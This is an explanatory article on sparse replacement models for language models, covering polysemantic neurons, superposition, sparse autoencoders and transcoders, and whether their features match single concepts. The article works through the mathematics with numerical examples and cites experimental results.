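# Sparse replacement models for language models: how they are built and whether their features match single concepts

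## Why neurons do not line up with concepts

A sparse replacement model is a copy of a trained language model in which a second network replaces some of the original parts, usually the MLP layers, and imitates what they do. The second network has a very large number of units, called features, but only a few are active on any given piece of text. Researchers build such models to find out how the original model, called the underlying model, arrives at its outputs. The underlying model computes with long lists of numbers that mostly mean nothing to a person. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, so that a chain of active features can be read as an explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and followed the features that led it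 to complete the acronym with "DAG". Their replacement networks had between 300,000 and 30 million features, of which on the order of a hundred were active at each token.

In the early 2020s, much of the field turned away from reading a language model's neurons, although they are the obvious units to read because the model already has them. Understanding the reasons requires some knowledge of what a neuron does inside a language model.

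### The path of a token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes weights that set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and adds the result to the stream. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's vector separately. Before either part reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size.

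The neurons sit in the MLP layer. In its simplest form the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,v_i$$

where $x$ is the residual stream vector and each $i$ is one neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adds a constant $b_i$, and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, the neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector ($v_i$ here) to the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated variant whose neurons can also take negative values, but the picture is the same.

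After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

### Polysemantic neurons

A *concept* is a property of the text that a person can name, such as "this is Korean" or "this is a citation". A *feature*, which some papers call a latent, is one unit of a trained sparse network, with a number (its activation) on every token. Papers often use one word for both, but whether a given feature matches a given concept has to be tested, and sometimes it doesn't.

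*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called *polysemantic*. An observer who knows that such a neuron fired and influenced the output can infer very little about what the text contained or why the neuron had that influence.

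### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn from the same point in a plane and spaced 120 degrees apart, can represent concepts A, B and C. A plane has only two dimensions, so the three arrows can't all be at right angles to each other. The overlap between any two (their dot product) is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5.

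We can store "A is present" as A's arrow and read each concept by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's own arrow. The reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If A and B are present together, their arrows add up to a vector pointing directly away from C, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, these give the right concepts at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. So the scheme works well only when concepts rarely occur together.

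The drawing also shows polysemantic neurons. If the horizontal and vertical axes are two neurons, and A's arrow lies along the horizontal one, then the horizontal neuron has the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The vertical neuron has the value of about 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Neither neuron corresponds to a single concept, even though each concept has its own direction.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn arrangements like this through ordinary training. (Their "features" are properties of the input, which is closer to what "concept" means here.) They made synthetic inputs from known concepts, each absent with some probability, and trained a network to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five concepts of varying importance and two dimensions, the network stored more concepts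 when they were rarer. When all five were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The reason is a trade between storing more and interfering more. For a network with no ReLU at the output, the loss behaves like

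$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the arrow for concept $i$ and $I_i$ is its importance. The left-hand sum is the price of leaving concepts out, and the right-hand sum is the price of overlap. Put in the three arrows from above, all with importance 1. Storing all three costs nothing on the left, but there are six ordered pairs with a squared overlap of 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Dropping one concept and storing the other two at right angles costs 1, so the linear network drops it. With a ReLU at the output, and only one concept present at a time, the negative overlaps cost nothing at all. The total for the triangle falls to zero and superposition wins. A pentagon is a little worse off, since neighbouring arrows overlap by about +0.31, but a small negative constant before the ReLU can clear away readings of that size.

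Large models have far more room for this than a plane does. A space of $n$ dimensions holds at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Most concepts are also rare in text, since few tokens relate to Korean or HTTP. Both conditions for superposition therefore seem to hold in language models. The experiments don't establish that superposition happens in language models, and Elhage and colleagues said it is very unclear how much carries over from toy networks to real ones.

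A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four concepts, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each concept requires a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If it fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.7$. The neuron with two meanings therefore gives the lower loss, even though no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues had also tried training language models with activations so sparse that superposition could not occur, and still got neurons with several meanings. That persuaded them to leave the language model as it is and separate the meanings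 after training.

### How bad are neurons really?

In late 2026 several researchers challenged this reasoning. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had worked on the image-model studies that made polysemantic neurons famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October, he argued that he and others had misread those neurons. The best-known case is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

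Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. Both figures are for the same model, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata grants that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing".

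More systematic work followed in November. In the Goodfire study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one computational role or one that dominated the others, though some were "genuinely polysemantic". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. By their count, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,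 Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features.

Together, these results make the strong activations of neurons in recent models look much more readable than they did in 2023. They don't eliminate superposition, because an MLP layer typically has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors its neurons write must overlap even if every neuron stands for one concept. The residual stream also has no preferred axes, as Elhage and colleagues point out, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes. Still, the blanket claim that neurons are useless as units is probably wrong, and a replacement model now has to do better than a baseline that needs no extra training.

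### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are overlapping directions, the natural next step is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this for one place in the underlying model. It takes an activation vector $x$ and tries to reproduce it as a sum of a few directions out of a long list. Bricken and colleagues computed the activation of feature $i$ as

$$f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i$$

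and the reconstruction as

$$\hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, the vectors $d_i$ are the decoder directions, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Their SAEs were trained on 8 billion activation vectors and decomposed the one-layer model's 512 neuron activations into 512 to 131,072 features, depending on the SAE. The training loss was the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most features to zero on most tokens, and under the right conditions this also separates concepts into different features.

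Two numbers describe the outcome. *L0* is the average number of features active per token. If 40 features fire on one token and 60 on the next, the L0 over the two is 50. *Reconstruction error* is the squared distance between the original vector and the SAE's version of it, which papers often divide by the variance of the original to get the fraction of variance unexplained. Reducing one number tends to increase the other. An SAE whose features never fire has an L0 of zero but reproduces nothing. With one feature for each of the 512 neurons, an SAE could copy them exactly, but nothing would be gained. Useful SAEs lie between these extremes, and it isn't obvious where, because neither number measures whether the features match concepts. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether an SAE was working, but had not found a satisfactory one.

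### From describing to tracing

Even a very good SAE describes the model's state at only one point. Explaining an output also requires knowing how the features at one point produce the features at the next, and an MLP layer lies between the two points.

Suppose one SAE covers the residual stream before an MLP layer and another covers it after. Feature P is active before the layer, feature Q is active after it, and we want to know how much P contributed to Q. Suppose also that P raises the input of one ReLU neuron in the layer by 2. On a prompt where nothing else affects this neuron, its activation is 2, all due to P. On another prompt, a feature R is also active and lowers the input by 3. The input is now −1, so the activation is zero and P contributes nothing through this neuron. The strength of the connection from P to Q therefore depends on which other features are active.

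Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that features are typically combinations of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing all of these neurons produces a circuit too large to read, and measuring only the effect on a single prompt doesn't separate what is particular to that prompt from what the model does in general. To address this, they use a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input and can therefore replace the whole layer, including its nonlinearity.

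In 2023 Bricken and colleagues used SAEs to break the neurons of a one-layer transformer into thousands of features, many of which a person could label. In 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues introduced the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team trained cross-layer transcoders for their 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

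## Why a sparsity penalty can separate concepts

A sparsity penalty increases the training loss when features are active on a token, so training favors features that keep the penalty low while still reproducing the target. The penalty doesn't refer to concepts. Giving each concept its own feature is the best way to keep the penalty low only if the activations are sums of concept directions, each concept is rare, and few concepts can occur together.

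Accurate reconstruction alone doesn't identify concepts. In a dense code, most features are active on most inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a dense code reconstructs the activations well, a rotated version of it may do equally well, so its directions needn't correspond to concepts. A sparsity penalty removes much of this ambiguity. If each input activates only about one feature, most rotations spread that activation across several features, which raises the penalty.

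### A calculation with two concepts

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with concept A along (1, 0) and concept B along (0, 1). Every input contains A, B or both, each at strength 1, and a share $p$ of inputs contains both. The possible activations are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

An aligned dictionary has one feature along each concept. A rotated dictionary has features along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all scaled to length 1. It needs three features because activations can't be negative. Both dictionaries reproduce every input perfectly, so only the penalty can make one score better than the other. The simplest penalty, called L1, adds up the feature activations.

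An input with only concept A has a penalty of 1 under the aligned dictionary, because one feature is active at strength 1. Under the rotated dictionary, the (1, 1) and (1, −1) features are each active at about 0.71, so the penalty is 1.41. An input with both concepts has a penalty of 2 under the aligned dictionary. Under the rotated dictionary, only the (1, 1) feature is active, at strength 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41.

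| Dictionary | L1 cost, one concept | L1 cost, both concepts | Average L1 cost | Average number of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 2 | $1+p$ | $1+p$ |
| Rotated | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | $2-p$ |
| Aligned, plus a feature for "both" | 1 | 1.41 | $1+0.41p$ | 1 |

The aligned dictionary has a lower L1 penalty than the rotated one only when $p$ is below about 0.41. Above that, the penalty favours a dictionary in which one feature fires on every input and the other two mean "A without B" and "B without A". Counting active features instead of adding up their activations raises this threshold to 0.5.

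Inputs with neither concept incur no penalty under any dictionary, so $p$ is the share of inputs with both concepts among those with at least one. If A and B occur independently, each would have to be present in about 59% of all inputs before the rotated dictionary had the lower penalty. Concepts in text are almost never that common. But even rare concepts can favor the rotated dictionary if they usually occur together. Suppose A and B are each present on about one token in a thousand, and 70% of the tokens that contain either contain both. Then $p$ is 0.7 and the rotated dictionary has the lower penalty.

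The last row of the table shows a problem with very wide dictionaries. If we keep the aligned features and add a third one along (1, 1), the penalty falls for any $p$ above zero. The new feature stands for "A and B together", which the other two could already express. When a dictionary has spare features, training therefore rewards using them for combinations. Real dictionaries do contain many features that look like this. In one of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Arguably, "the" in mathematical text is a concept of its own, but the penalty would reward the feature even if it were not.

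The calculation also assumes that each concept is a single direction. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the sparsity constraint as an additional hypothesis that single-meaning directions exist and that each activation uses only a few of them. If a behaviour instead varies across 16 perpendicular directions, a vector of length 1 spread evenly over them has 16 activations of 0.25. Its L1 penalty is 4, compared with 1 for a vector of the same length along one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a minimal model to argue that this can happen to reasoning. Even if the dictionary could express the behaviour perfectly, an L1 objective can favour features for particular tokens that tend to accompany it. The model is idealised and leaves out how a full SAE learns, so it shows a possible mechanism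 but not how often the problem arises.

### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

The idea of finding meaningful parts through sparsity is older than language models. Cells called simple cells, in the visual cortex of mammals, respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, investigated whether a preference for sparse codes is enough to account for this. They described each image as a weighted sum of patterns and learned the patterns by minimising

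$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $I$ is the image, $\phi_i$ is a pattern, $a_i$ is its weight in that image, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters. The function $S$ grows with the size of the weight, and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. They tried three choices for $S$, including the absolute value, which is the L1 penalty, and got similar results with all of them. The loss has the same two parts as that of an SAE. The main difference is that Olshausen and Field had no encoder. They solved for the weights of each image by repeated adjustment.

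They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the patterns became small, oriented, edge-like shapes, similar to those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Principal components analysis instead finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Its patterns spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority don't resemble anything known in the visual cortex.

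Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images, each built from a few components. It recovered the components in all three tests, including one in which they overlapped. These tests are closer than the photographs to what interpretability researchers need, because the right answer was known. For photographs, Olshausen and Field could only conjecture that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough for any given image. Anyone who trains an SAE makes the same conjecture about a language model. A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), considers codes with more elements than the effective number of dimensions in the input, as in superposition.

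### When sparse codes provably recover the concepts

To recover the concepts, we have to learn their directions and work out which concepts are present in a given activation vector.

Suppose first that we already know the directions and only need to find which concepts a vector contains. If there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions produce the same vector, but requiring the combination to be sparse can leave only one. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no vector can be produced by two different combinations of at most $k$ directions each. Otherwise, subtracting one combination from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero,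 which is impossible with a spark that large. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses this condition to prove that, in an idealised setting, one can recover sparse underlying variables from a trained network's representation.

In the earlier example, the arrows for A, B and C are spaced 120 degrees apart. Any two are independent but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee holds for only one concept at a time. When A and B are both active, their sum equals minus C, so a description using C alone is sparser but wrong. A ReLU excludes this particular mistake because it doesn't allow negative activations.

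The spark of a large dictionary is impractical to compute, so many results rely on *coherence*, the largest overlap between any two directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the usual result, which is that minimising squared error plus an L1 penalty can pick out the right features if the number of active concepts times the coherence is small enough. When coherence is low, no small group of wrong features can add up to a right one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that when coherence is high, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector, and calls this "a stubborn issue in SAEs".

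For an SAE the directions are unknown as well. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that the data can determine them, up to their order and scale and the division of one concept among several features. Their conditions resemble those of the two-concept example:

- Each input contains at most a small, fixed number of concepts.
- A concept that is present has a reasonable strength on average.
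- The directions are nearly at right angles to each other.
- Of the inputs that contain one concept, the share that also contain any given other concept is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of concepts.

Earlier theorems typically assumed that the number of concepts is known, and many also assumed that a particular random process generated the data. Chen and colleagues need neither assumption for this result.

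The limit on co-occurrence is hard to satisfy. In a simulation with 256 concepts, where the limit $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 6%, the share of concepts that the SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that value. With a million concepts, the limit would be 0.1%. Text very likely exceeds it all the time, since far more than one in a thousand tokens of legal writing must also be about the United States. Recovery may still be possible in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

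Chen and colleagues also proved that, after a simplified training procedure, every concept has at least one unit that points almost exactly along its direction. The procedure keeps units sparse with a fixed negative constant before the nonlinearity instead of an L1 penalty, so that each unit fires on only a small share of inputs. The proof also assumes that concept directions are random and that each unit learns independently of the others. It supports the general idea that sparsity can separate concepts but doesn't cover the way people usually train SAEs or transcoders.

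### Right directions, wrong activations

An SAE can learn every direction correctly and still miss concepts that are present. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with the same three arrows, where A, B and C are present at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder takes the dot product with each arrow, which gives 0.3 for A, 0 for B and −0.3 for C. After the ReLU, only A is left, at less than half its true strength. They show that full recovery is guaranteed as the concepts become so sparse that almost every input contains at most one. Their analysis leaves out the L1 penalty and uses the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, while many SAEs use separate weights.

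A more powerful encoder could do better on this example. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the standard encoder, one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, is not expressive enough to compute the solutions that the classical theorems describe. It adds that little is known about whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions of those theorems. Bricken and colleagues had chosen the weak encoder partly because they worried that stronger methods might extract information from the activations that the underlying model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the model can probably read whatever the encoder can. A stronger encoder might therefore solve the mathematical problem better without describing the model better.

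### The same argument for transcoders

These arguments mostly concern SAEs, but they are also relevant to transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) points out that SAEs, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders have the same encoder and decoder structure and differ only in their inputs and outputs. The sparsity penalty calculation therefore applies to all three.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs and transcoders in one framework and found that a dictionary can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering a single true concept, as the rotated dictionary does. They analysed the loss without the L1 penalty, which would exclude some of these solutions.

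Training can also get stuck, so it may not find the right code even when that code has the lowest loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two concepts at right angles and two features. One feature fires for both concepts and writes their average, and the other never fires. The total squared error is 1, although a perfect solution exists. The gradient is zero, so no small change to the encoder or the decoder alone reduces the error. Tang and colleagues also prove that such traps exist for a wide range of ways in which features can mix concepts.

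To measure recovery, they made synthetic data from 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, each absent at least 99% of the time, and trained dictionaries of 16,000 features. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's encoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the true direction. The best kinds of SAE recovered about 85% of the concepts, and a transcoder recovered 23.6%. The gap is partly due to the strict threshold, because the transcoder's best matches had an average similarity of 0.84. A plain ReLU SAE recovered none, and its best matches averaged about 0.2. Since 16,000 random directions would score about 0.15, that run had probably failed to learn much, so it is weak evidence against L1 penalties. The transcoder result is more concerning because the data were linear and sparse by construction, and most concepts still had no closely matching encoder vector in the transcoder.

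### The test on a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, two years before the SAE theorems described above, so they had to find out by experiment whether a sparsity penalty would separate a language model's concepts.

They had some reason for doubt, since sparsity inside the language model had not prevented polysemantic neurons. But the next-token loss can favour mixed units, whereas an SAE is trained on squared error, which need not. If the four concepts in the earlier example have targets at right angles to one another, the average squared error is 0.5 whether the single on-or-off unit fires for one concept or two. Mixing concepts doesn't reduce the error here, so a sparsity penalty has a chance to separate them.

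Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the model's 512 neurons and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. They picked a few features whose meanings a simple program could check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% where the activation is strong and 25% where it is barely above zero. The feature also misses some Arabic text. In their examples, it didn't fire on the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature did.

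No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, also yielded an Arabic feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

The strongest evidence comes from the features' effects on the model's output. The SAE was trained only on the MLP activations, without information about how the rest of the model used them. Even so, removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing features at high values made the model write the kind of text those features seemed to represent. There would be no particular reason to expect these effects from a direction that only helped the SAE reconstruct activations with a lower sparsity penalty.

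The other hand-picked features, for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64-encoded text, gave similar results, though some matched their simple tests less well. The correlation was 0.8 for DNA but only 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the low base64 correlation to the test, which also accepted hexadecimal strings that had a feature of their own.

To find out whether ordinary features were as clear, one of the team scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at 412 samples from the whole range of activations, because neurons often seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable" and 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The sample was small and had a single judge, but an automated check also favored features.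 Given a written explanation of a feature, Anthropic's model Claude could tell which tokens the feature promoted 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. The ratings left out 460 features that never or almost never fired.

These features could reflect patterns in the text that any network would pass along. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features each responded to one particular token, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. An SAE can therefore find simple features in a network that has learned nothing, but the richer ones seem to depend on what the model has learned.

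Bricken and colleagues also replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction. With 4,096 features, this kept 79% of the improvement in next-token loss that the MLP layer provides, and with 131,072 features it kept 94.5%. They warned against reading these percentages as the share of the model that people now understand. They didn't think each feature had only one meaning, and they suspected that the weak activations carried other meanings.

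## Replacing one MLP layer with a transcoder

An SAE reproduces a vector that the model has already computed, so the MLP layer still has to run. A transcoder can replace the layer because it estimates the layer's output from the layer's input. Others had proposed transcoders before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to examine them in detail.

### From the MLP's input to its output

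The input $x$ is the token's residual stream vector after the normalisation step. The transcoder computes feature activations $z(x)$ and then a predicted output $\text{TC}(x)$:

$$z(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector. As in an SAE, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants. The transcoder is a much wider MLP layer in which few units are active at once, and each feature works like a neuron in an ordinary MLP layer. The feature's encoder vector determines how strongly it activates, and the feature adds its activation times its decoder vector to the output.

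Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

where the last term is the L1 penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Many later transcoders enforce sparsity in other ways.

For example, a transcoder with two features might receive the input $x=(2,1)$. The first feature has the encoder vector (1, 0) and the constant −1, so its activation is 1. The second has the encoder vector (−1, 1) and no constant, so the ReLU turns its value of −1 into 0. If the first feature's decoder vector is (0, 3) and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is (0.5, 0), the prediction is (0.5, 3). If the MLP layer's real output is (0.5, 2.8), the squared error is 0.04. With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty adds 0.01, for a loss of 0.05. An SAE with these weights would have to match the input (2, 1) instead, and its squared error would be 6.25.

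The transcoder is trained to reproduce only the MLP's output. The loss doesn't reward features for matching concepts, so whether they do is as open a question as it is for SAEs. Because the MLP's input and output are different vectors, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in unrelated directions. For example, a feature might fire on a description of France's capital and add the direction for "Paris" to the output. A good label would have to cover both what makes the feature fire and what it adds.

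To train their transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues ran language models on 60 million tokens of web text and recorded the MLP's input and output at each token. Each transcoder had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so those for GPT-2 small had 24,576 features for 768 dimensions. A training run took from about 30 minutes for GPT-2 small to 3.5 hours for Pythia-1.4B, their largest model.

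Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders were at least on par with SAEs, based partly on how much the next-token loss rose at a given L0 when each network's output replaced the MLP's. This comparison may have favoured transcoders because they trained both kinds of network with a learning rate they had tuned on transcoders.

### Does the harder target give better features?

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE, which receives as input the same vector it must reconstruct. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether the harder task leads to better or worse features. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active per token. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, and a good method should recover those vectors.

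They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, 8 of which could be active at once. For every neuron's output vector, they found the most similar decoder vector in each. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error. It also did better when both methods had 4 or 16 active features, so its advantage doesn't depend on matching the number of active features to the number of active neurons in the MLP.

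Korznikov and colleagues think an SAE can reach a low error with directions that help reconstruction but that the MLP doesn't use. A transcoder must also reproduce how the output changes with the input, which rules out many of those solutions. Still, a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the transcoder's features were often far from the true vectors.

In the synthetic test by Tang and colleagues, SAEs recovered far more concepts than a transcoder. That test compared encoder vectors with the directions behind artificial data, while Korznikov and colleagues compared decoder vectors with what a trained MLP's neurons write, so the results don't contradict each other. Korznikov and colleagues' newer test is closer to how people use transcoders, but it used a tiny model whose MLP was already sparse, unlike the MLP layers of ordinary language models.

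### How much one feature adds to another

The main reason to use a transcoder is that it makes the connections between features easy to calculate. Because the residual stream is a running total, an active feature $i$ in an earlier transcoder contributes its activation $z_i$ times its decoder vector to what a later MLP layer reads. A later feature $j$ takes the dot product of the whole total with its encoder vector. Ignoring normalisation for the moment, feature $i$ therefore contributes

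$$z_i\,\big(d_i\cdot e_j\big)$$

to the input of feature $j$, where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of $j$.

If feature $i$ has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.4, feature $i$ adds 1.2 to the input of feature $j$. On a prompt where its activation is 5, it adds 2. The dot product stays at 0.4 on every prompt because it depends only on the trained weights.

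This is only the direct effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$. Feature $i$ may also activate features in the layers between them, which then affect feature $j$, and the same formula gives the effect at each step.

The formula describes the input to feature $j$ before its ReLU. If feature $i$ contributes 1.2 and everything else adds up to −0.7, feature $j$ has an activation of 0.5, which would be zero without feature $i$. If everything else adds up to −2, feature $j$ stays at zero and the contribution from feature $i$ has no effect on the output. For this reason, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the formula only for later features that are active on the given input.

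Normalisation rescales the contributions in this formula. If it halves the stream at a token, feature $i$ contributes 0.6 instead of 1.2. Dunefsky and colleagues treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after. The constant varies between prompts, but at any one token it is the same for everything that feeds into a given layer, so it doesn't change which earlier features matter most.

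SAE features before and after an MLP layer don't allow this calculation, because the strength of the connection between them depends on which other features are active. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish surname feature that is important for a feature after the MLP on one prompt. That doesn't tell us whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature would fail to activate it on another prompt. Averaging over many prompts gives a typical strength but no longer shows what mattered on a particular one. With transcoders, we can compare the Polish and English features' dot products with the later feature.

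A transcoder is still nonlinear, but each feature has its own single threshold, which can be inspected directly. The dot products also describe the transcoder, not the original MLP, so no feature accounts for the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict.

### Through an attention head

A feature can also affect later tokens through attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Besides weighting the earlier tokens, a head multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix, usually written $W_{OV}$, before it adds the results to the current token's stream. If feature $i$ is active on an earlier token and the head gives that token a weight of $a$, the contribution to feature $j$ on the current token is

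$$z_i\,a\,\big(e_j\cdot W_{OV}\,d_i\big)$$

again leaving out normalisation. With an activation of 3, an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.6 for the term in brackets, feature $i$ adds 0.9. The term in brackets is again the same on every prompt.

The attention weight is a highly nonlinear function of what both tokens contain. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the weights the head produced on the prompt as constants. This shows what information the head moved, but not why it attended to that token, so a feature that mainly directs a head's attention could look unimportant.

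Later work on tracing keeps this simplification. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt, which makes every direct effect between features linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same and describes the routes from one feature to another with a single matrix between the decoder vector and the encoder vector.

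### Reading a feature from its weights

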